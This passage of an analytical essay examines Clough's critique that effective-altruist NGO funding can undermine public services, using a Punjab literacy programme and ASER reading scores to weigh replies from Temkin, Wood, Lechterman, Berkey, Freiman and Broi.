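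Another philosopher, Larry Temkin, used Deaton's argument to question effective altruism. In Temkin's view, one donation to a good charity helps a few people a great deal and only slightly reduces a government's responsiveness, so each donor seems right to give. But if many donors reason this way, the harms may add up to a government that neglects everyone. Temkin no longer thinks people should donate to NGOs in the poorest and most aid-dependent countries, and has suggested helping poor people in better-governed middle-income countries, such as India, instead. Clough's fieldwork is a reason for caution about that advice, because she saw NGOs weaken government schools in India.

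Liberman adds that aid cannot make a government less responsive to the needs of people who have no influence over it to begin with, such as refugees and those denied citizenship. The same reasoning limits Clough's argument, because the departure of parents whom officials never listened to does not reduce the effective pressure on officials to improve a school.

The aid researcher Terence Wood (2023), in *Is it morally wrong to donate to NGOs?*, a review of Temkin's book *Being Good in a World of Need*, argues that NGOs are unlikely to do serious damage to governance. Wood, who wrote the review with support from the Gates Foundation, makes three main points:

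- Most countries receive too little aid for it to distort their politics much. Between 2015 and 2019, aid from governments and international bodies averaged less than 10% of government revenue in more than half of recipient countries, and NGOs generally bring in much less than that.
- Deaton's argument is about money that goes to governments and spares them from taxing their citizens. NGOs' money goes to communities and families.
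- Researchers have studied aid's effects on democracy, trust in institutions, public spending and what citizens demand of their governments. Their results vary with the type of aid, but Wood concludes that they do not fit the belief that aid, and NGO aid in particular, tends to undermine governance.

This is a good answer to a general claim that charity ruins governments, although the figure on aid is less reassuring about the very poor countries Temkin had in mind. It is a weaker answer to Clough, because an NGO that spends very little compared with the national government can still be the largest employer of health workers in a village. National measures of democracy or trust would not detect the loss of one volunteer, or a teacher who has stopped preparing lessons.

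Wood considers whether people helped by NGOs might become complacent and stop holding their governments to account, and replies that Australians are well off and still make demands of their government. But Clough is concerned about people who no longer use a public service, and they could lose interest in it without becoming rich.

Wood's last objection is that refusing to donate would abandon people in acute need. By the Ugandan study's estimates, keeping the NGO out of villages with no government health worker meant about 84 more infant deaths per 1,000 births.

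## What donors should do instead, and whether effective altruists can accept it

Clough wants donors to weigh broader kinds of evidence and to support advocacy groups that hold governments to account for public services. Lechterman lists her among the critics who encourage effective altruists to invest in political advocacy. He contrasts them with Acemoglu, Deaton and Srinivasan, who are more sceptical that the movement could do so. Her two recommendations depend on each other. A campaign for better clinics across a whole country has no control group, so a donor who insists on trials could never fund one.

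Donors could also help the state directly. *Effective Altruism, RCTs, NGOs, & the Government End-Game* (2015), a blog post published three weeks after Clough's essay, argues that social programmes need governments to last and reach enough people. On this view, the best NGOs provide services where the government can't, help willing officials build up their own, and test models that governments might copy. Good Ventures had just given GiveDirectly $25 million, and the post describes as good news that several Kenyan governors had asked GiveDirectly about running cash transfers in their counties.

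Clough finds in her 2018 draft paper that partnered provision rarely changes much, even though it looks like a good answer to skimming and, as she agrees, avoids competing with the state. She uses a literacy programme in the Indian state of Punjab to explain why.

### The literacy programme in Punjab

In 2007 an official named Krishan Kumar took over Punjab's education department. He was known for his honesty, and a newspaper reported that it had once got him transferred nine times in 12 months. The following year he brought in a large Indian NGO to teach reading in the state's 13,500 government primary schools. The NGO trained teachers to test their pupils, group them by reading level and give each group suitable lessons. It supplied the materials, about 1,000 coordinators and some 10,000 volunteers.

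The first year was disappointing. The most motivated teachers used the new lessons and reported progress, but most teachers did not use them properly. Teachers were often absent, the department rarely suspended or dismissed anyone for it, and promotion did not depend on performance.

In April 2009 Kumar recruited hard-working government teachers as additional monitors. He posted them far from home so that local networks could not influence them, and had them visit schools unannounced. He gave his phone number to everyone on the programme, and when someone reported a problem he immediately rang the district officer or the teacher. He could not easily dismiss teachers, but he could transfer them. The NGO's staff also checked on schools, but they needed the department's cooperation and had no authority over teachers, so they mostly left discipline to the government's monitors. One senior official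 guessed that the share of teachers making a real effort rose from 25% to 70%.

The state government transferred Kumar in February 2011, a year before an election. Newspapers blamed a dispute with the education minister over the hiring of teachers, while Clough's interviewees blamed the teachers' unions. Leaders of one union told her they had organised rallies, boycotted training sessions and won over parents by saying the government was going to privatise the schools. The NGO's agreement lapsed in 2012, and the programme closed in May 2013.

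Clough compares these accounts with the Annual Status of Education Report (ASER), a survey of children in rural India. According to the Australian Council for Educational Research's *The Annual Status of Education Report survey*, volunteers visit children at home and ask them to read aloud. The first-year text has four sentences, and the second-year text has eight to ten. The table gives the percentage of third-year government-school pupils who could read a first-year text, and the percentage of fifth-year pupils who could read a second-year text.

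| Year | Third year, Punjab | Third year, all India | Fifth year, Punjab | Events in Punjab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 38.8 | 45.8 | 44.3 | |
| 2007 | 47.8 | 46.7 | 65.9 | Kumar in post |
| 2008 | 40.9 | 46.9 | 61.3 | NGO programme begins |
| 2009 | 44.2 | 43.8 | 64.3 | Monitors start in April |
| 2010 | 52.4 | 42.5 | 68.7 | |
| 2011 | 57.3 | 35.2 | 71.9 | Kumar leaves in February |
| 2012 | 51.4 | 32.4 | 69.5 | NGO's agreement lapses |
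| 2013 | 52.3 | 32.6 | 66.5 | Programme closes in May |
| 2014 | 42.4 | 31.8 | 60.9 | |

### Whether the reading scores support Clough's explanation

Clough concludes that Punjab's schools improved because the NGO's lessons came with monitors and a boss, Kumar, who acted on the monitors' reports. She rules out a national trend, since third-year reading in Punjab rose by 16.4 percentage points between 2008 and 2011 while the all-India figure fell by 11.7. She also rules out the NGO's resources alone, because scores began to fall while the NGO was still there, and monitoring alone, because the monitors stayed on after Kumar left.

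The dates fit her account less closely than she suggests. ASER's volunteers collect their data between September and November, so they recorded the 2011 peak at least seven months after Kumar's transfer. This delay is not a serious problem in itself, because children learn to read over several years, and most third-year pupils in autumn 2011 would have spent their first two years of school under his monitors.

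But the same reasoning makes the 2013 figure hard for Clough to explain. Most third-year pupils that autumn would have started school after Kumar left, yet 52.3% of them could read the text, almost the same share as in 2010. Two-thirds of the fall from the peak came between 2013 and 2014, after the programme had closed. The NGO's lessons may therefore have kept helping without Kumar, although Clough's interviewees said the programme fell apart once he left.

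The largest improvement in the table came before the NGO arrived. Fifth-year reading rose by 21.6 points between 2006 and 2007, about twice its rise between 2008 and 2011. By Clough's account, Kumar had been in post for 21 months when the programme began, so his enforcement might have produced some of this jump. Survey error might also explain part of it. Third-year reading rose by 9 points in the same year and then lost most of that gain in 2008, which suggests that single-year changes deserve little weight.

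Clough rejects the idea that Kumar's reforms could explain everything. One of her reasons is that scores rose slightly after the NGO arrived but before the monitors started. The survey cannot show this, because scores were lower in autumn 2008 than a year earlier, and by autumn 2009 the monitors had been at work for about five months. Her evidence that the lessons did a little good on their own comes from interviews. Her better reason, also based on interviews, is that the monitors spent their time making teachers use the NGO's lessons in particular.

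Comparing schools might have shown whether the programme or Kumar's enforcement improved reading. By its third year the programme was running in only 8,100 schools, because a dispute with local councils had removed it from the other 40%. If reading improved just as much in the schools that lost the programme, Kumar's enforcement would be the likelier cause. The statewide averages combine the two groups, so they can't show whether this happened.

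The scores also don't clearly show that the gains disappeared. Punjab's third-year figure in 2014 was only 1.5 points above its 2008 level, but the national figure had fallen by 15.1 points over the same period. Punjab went from 6 points below the national figure in 2008 to 22.1 above it in 2011, and was still 10.6 above it in 2014. Anyone who judges the rise against the national trend should judge the fall the same way, and by that measure more than half of the gain survived.

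It may not be a fair benchmark for either. The share of rural Indian children in private schools grew from 18.7% in 2006 to 25.6% in 2011, according to the ASER Centre (2012). If the families who left government schools tended to have the better readers, average scores there would have fallen even if the teaching had stayed the same.

When Clough visited nine schools in 2014, hard-working teachers were still using the lessons and had mended the NGO's books with tape, while teachers with a reputation for shirking could not produce any of the materials. She infers that partnerships without reform widen the gap between schools. But she had asked people who knew the programme to take her to both kinds of teacher, and they may have chosen teachers partly by how the programme had turned out in their classrooms.

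The interviews are good evidence that enforcement changed teachers' behaviour and that politics ended it, especially since union leaders took credit for ending it. It is much less certain that the improvement required both the NGO and the reforms. There may eventually be a second test, because Kumar later returned to Punjab as education secretary and began to restore the programme. Clough told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that this made her much more optimistic and that she planned to extend her study.

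### From partnerships to advocacy

Clough advises donors who still want to work with governments to study the politics first and look for the rare moments when a reformer has real power. In Punjab, that meant the years before an election drew near. Elsewhere, she argues, an NGO that avoids conflict with officials is unlikely to improve the worst services, so "we may need to look to traditional advocacy style organizations".

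The Punjab case shows why a partnership may not be enough, but it doesn't show that advocacy would have worked better. No group in Clough's account campaigned successfully for better teaching. The pressure that improved schools came from inside the government, and the organised groups that influenced politicians did so to oppose the reforms. The union leaders also said that parents and villagers had supported them. A group trying to help parents hold teachers to account would have had to persuade those parents first, and then face unions that could threaten a government with the loss of teachers' votes.

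Lechterman accepts much of the case against direct aid but doubts that rich donors should simply move their money into advocacy. He argues that trying to reform institutions can be worthwhile even when success is unlikely, because the possible gains are so large. His example is China's agricultural reforms, which have been credited with lifting 800 million people out of poverty. The example shows how much a reform can achieve, but it is weak evidence of what a foreign donor can accomplish by funding one.

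Lechterman's first worry is that effective altruists would choose campaigns by what they can measure. Peter Singer had praised an Oxfam campaign that persuaded Ghana's government to spend oil money on small farmers, and estimated its one-year return at 580%. Lechterman replies that the campaign relied on decades of work building expertise and local partnerships, which donors would not have paid for if they had judged each campaign separately. The return would also look much less impressive if the government reversed the policy in its next budget.

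He draws on the political scientist Steven Teles, who argues that liberal foundations in the United States became preoccupied with measurable results while conservative ones built strong organisations and gave them more freedom. Teles thinks this helps explain the conservative movement's success. Punjab shows the danger of measuring too soon. A donor who checked reading scores there in autumn 2011 would have seen the best results on record, even though the official responsible for them had been removed months earlier.

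This is a good reason to fund organisations for longer and judge them less often. Effective altruists could do that, and Lechterman agrees that nothing in their official commitments prevents it. The $25 million for GiveDirectly came without restrictions, although trial evidence also supported GiveDirectly.

Lechterman's second worry is about fairness, and better measurement would not resolve it. He describes how a few large foundations spent nearly two decades promoting competition and performance-based evaluation in American public schools. Surveys found that ordinary people were much less keen on such reforms than the wealthy were, but opponents had less money to make their case. Lechterman compares this to shouting down an opponent at a town meeting. The unfairness is greater when donors campaign in a poor country, because the people affected have far less money to argue back.

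How far this applies to Clough's proposal depends on what the advocacy group does. Publishing teachers' attendance records, or helping parents to make complaints, gives local people more influence. Campaigning for a particular way of paying teachers puts the donor's opinion in competition with theirs. Lechterman offers some partial solutions:

- Donors can treat a charity's programme as a temporary demonstration, and hand it over to local authorities if the people it serves approve. As Clough notes, governments have rarely taken over services that NGOs began.
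- They can help poor people to organise and speak for themselves. Outside money can make a movement look less legitimate, however, and local elites may take control of it.
- They can limit their own campaigning to opposing other powerful interests, such as tobacco companies in developing countries.

Punjab's larger unions might seem to qualify as a powerful interest, because some of them exchanged votes for protection from discipline. They were also associations of local workers, and leaders of one of the seven unions Clough interviewed said they had won parents over by warning of privatisation. If that union's opponents had received foreign money, parents would have found the warning easier to believe.

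### Whether Clough's objection refutes effective altruism

In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, the philosopher Gabriel distinguishes a thin version of effective altruism from a thick one. The thin version is that people should use a substantial part of their spare resources to do the most good they can, and that they can work out how by carefully analysing evidence. The thick version adds that good means welfare, and that people should maximise total welfare and compare programmes using tools such as cost-effectiveness analysis and randomisation.

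Gabriel criticises the thick version. Like Clough, he argues that relying on trials may have led effective altruists to overlook campaigning, since trials suit projects that researchers can divide among hundreds or thousands of people or villages. He still thinks the movement deserves support, because it could fix many of its problems.

Some of Gabriel's objections concern values. He imagines NGOs asking a donor to fund a campaign for factory safety laws that would save lives but reduce the number of jobs. He expects most effective altruists to refuse, and thinks this neglects workers' right to protection from dangerous conditions. Clough's objection does not rely on rights. She cares about the pupils in a declining government school because they are worse off, and an effective altruist would care about them for the same reason.

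She therefore objects to the movement's practice, not its principle. In the passages on Leiter Reports, she accepts that effective altruists are committed to choosing charities by evidence but objects to how they interpret it. People inside the movement, such as Klop, can make the same objection, and Koch and Klop published their critique on the movement's online forum.

This matters because several well-known defences deal only with the principle. In July 2015 Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours answered the movement's critics with a post called "Effective Altruists Love Systemic Change". Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, argues that any plausible version of the institutional critique is consistent with the movement's core commitments. If the evidence favours institutional reform, effective altruists should support it, and Berkey allows that they might have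 to devote most of their money and time to it. They already support work to prevent global catastrophes, which has a small chance of doing an enormous amount of good, so they can't reject political reform merely because it is unlikely to succeed.

Berkey's argument succeeds against critics who say that effective altruists cannot value reform. It does not weaken Clough's complaint, because a donor can support immigration reform in the United States and also pay for a school in India that damages the one next door.

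Freiman makes a similar defence using the example of children drowning in a lake, where volunteers can either rescue them or help to build a fence. One more builder would make no difference to the fence, so a new volunteer should be a lifeguard. Clough's worry, applied here, is that the townspeople may see the lifeguards and stop building. If the delay leads to more deaths than the lifeguards prevent, Freiman's own rule that people should do the most good they can would count against sending them. He could reply that one extra lifeguard won't change anyone's mind. That reply is convincing for a small donor, but less so for GiveWell when it pays for most of a country's bed nets.

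An effective altruist can also accept Clough's criticism without accepting her remedy. If a charity harms a government service, the donor can subtract that harm from the charity's estimated benefit, as GiveWell now does for some effects on other funders, or ask the charity to stop hiring government health workers. Funding advocacy is a separate decision that depends on whether advocacy would do more good than the alternatives.

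*Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* (2019), by Antonin Broi, cites Clough and suggests why the movement could get that decision wrong by using its usual methods. These methods tend to assume diminishing returns, where each extra dollar spent on a problem does less good than the one before. In political campaigns, later dollars can do more good than earlier ones. In Broi's example, lobbying members of parliament achieves little until a majority agrees, and then it achieves a great deal at once.

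Suppose a health law needs 51 votes, each vote costs $10,000 of lobbying, and the law would save 1,000 lives. The first $500,000 saves nobody, and the next $10,000 saves all 1,000. A donor who asks only what the first $10,000 would achieve will never begin. If success is certain, the full $510,000 campaign costs $510 a life, far below MacAskill's estimate of $3,400 for bed nets. At a 20% chance of success the expected cost is $2,550 a life, and at 10% it is $5,100. The two options are equal at 15%, and it would be hard to know in advance whether a real campaign's chance of success was above or below that.

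In his *Summary of my academic paper “Effective Altruism and Systemic Change”* (2019), Broi finds the objection unconvincing as it stands because nobody has shown that returns of this kind are common. He suggests that researchers could rank causes by what a large sum would achieve rather than what the next dollar would. Broi also notes that some critics think easy gains hinder deeper reform. If they are right, a donor comparing bed nets with a campaign for better public health care would have to count the support the campaign might lose because of the nets.
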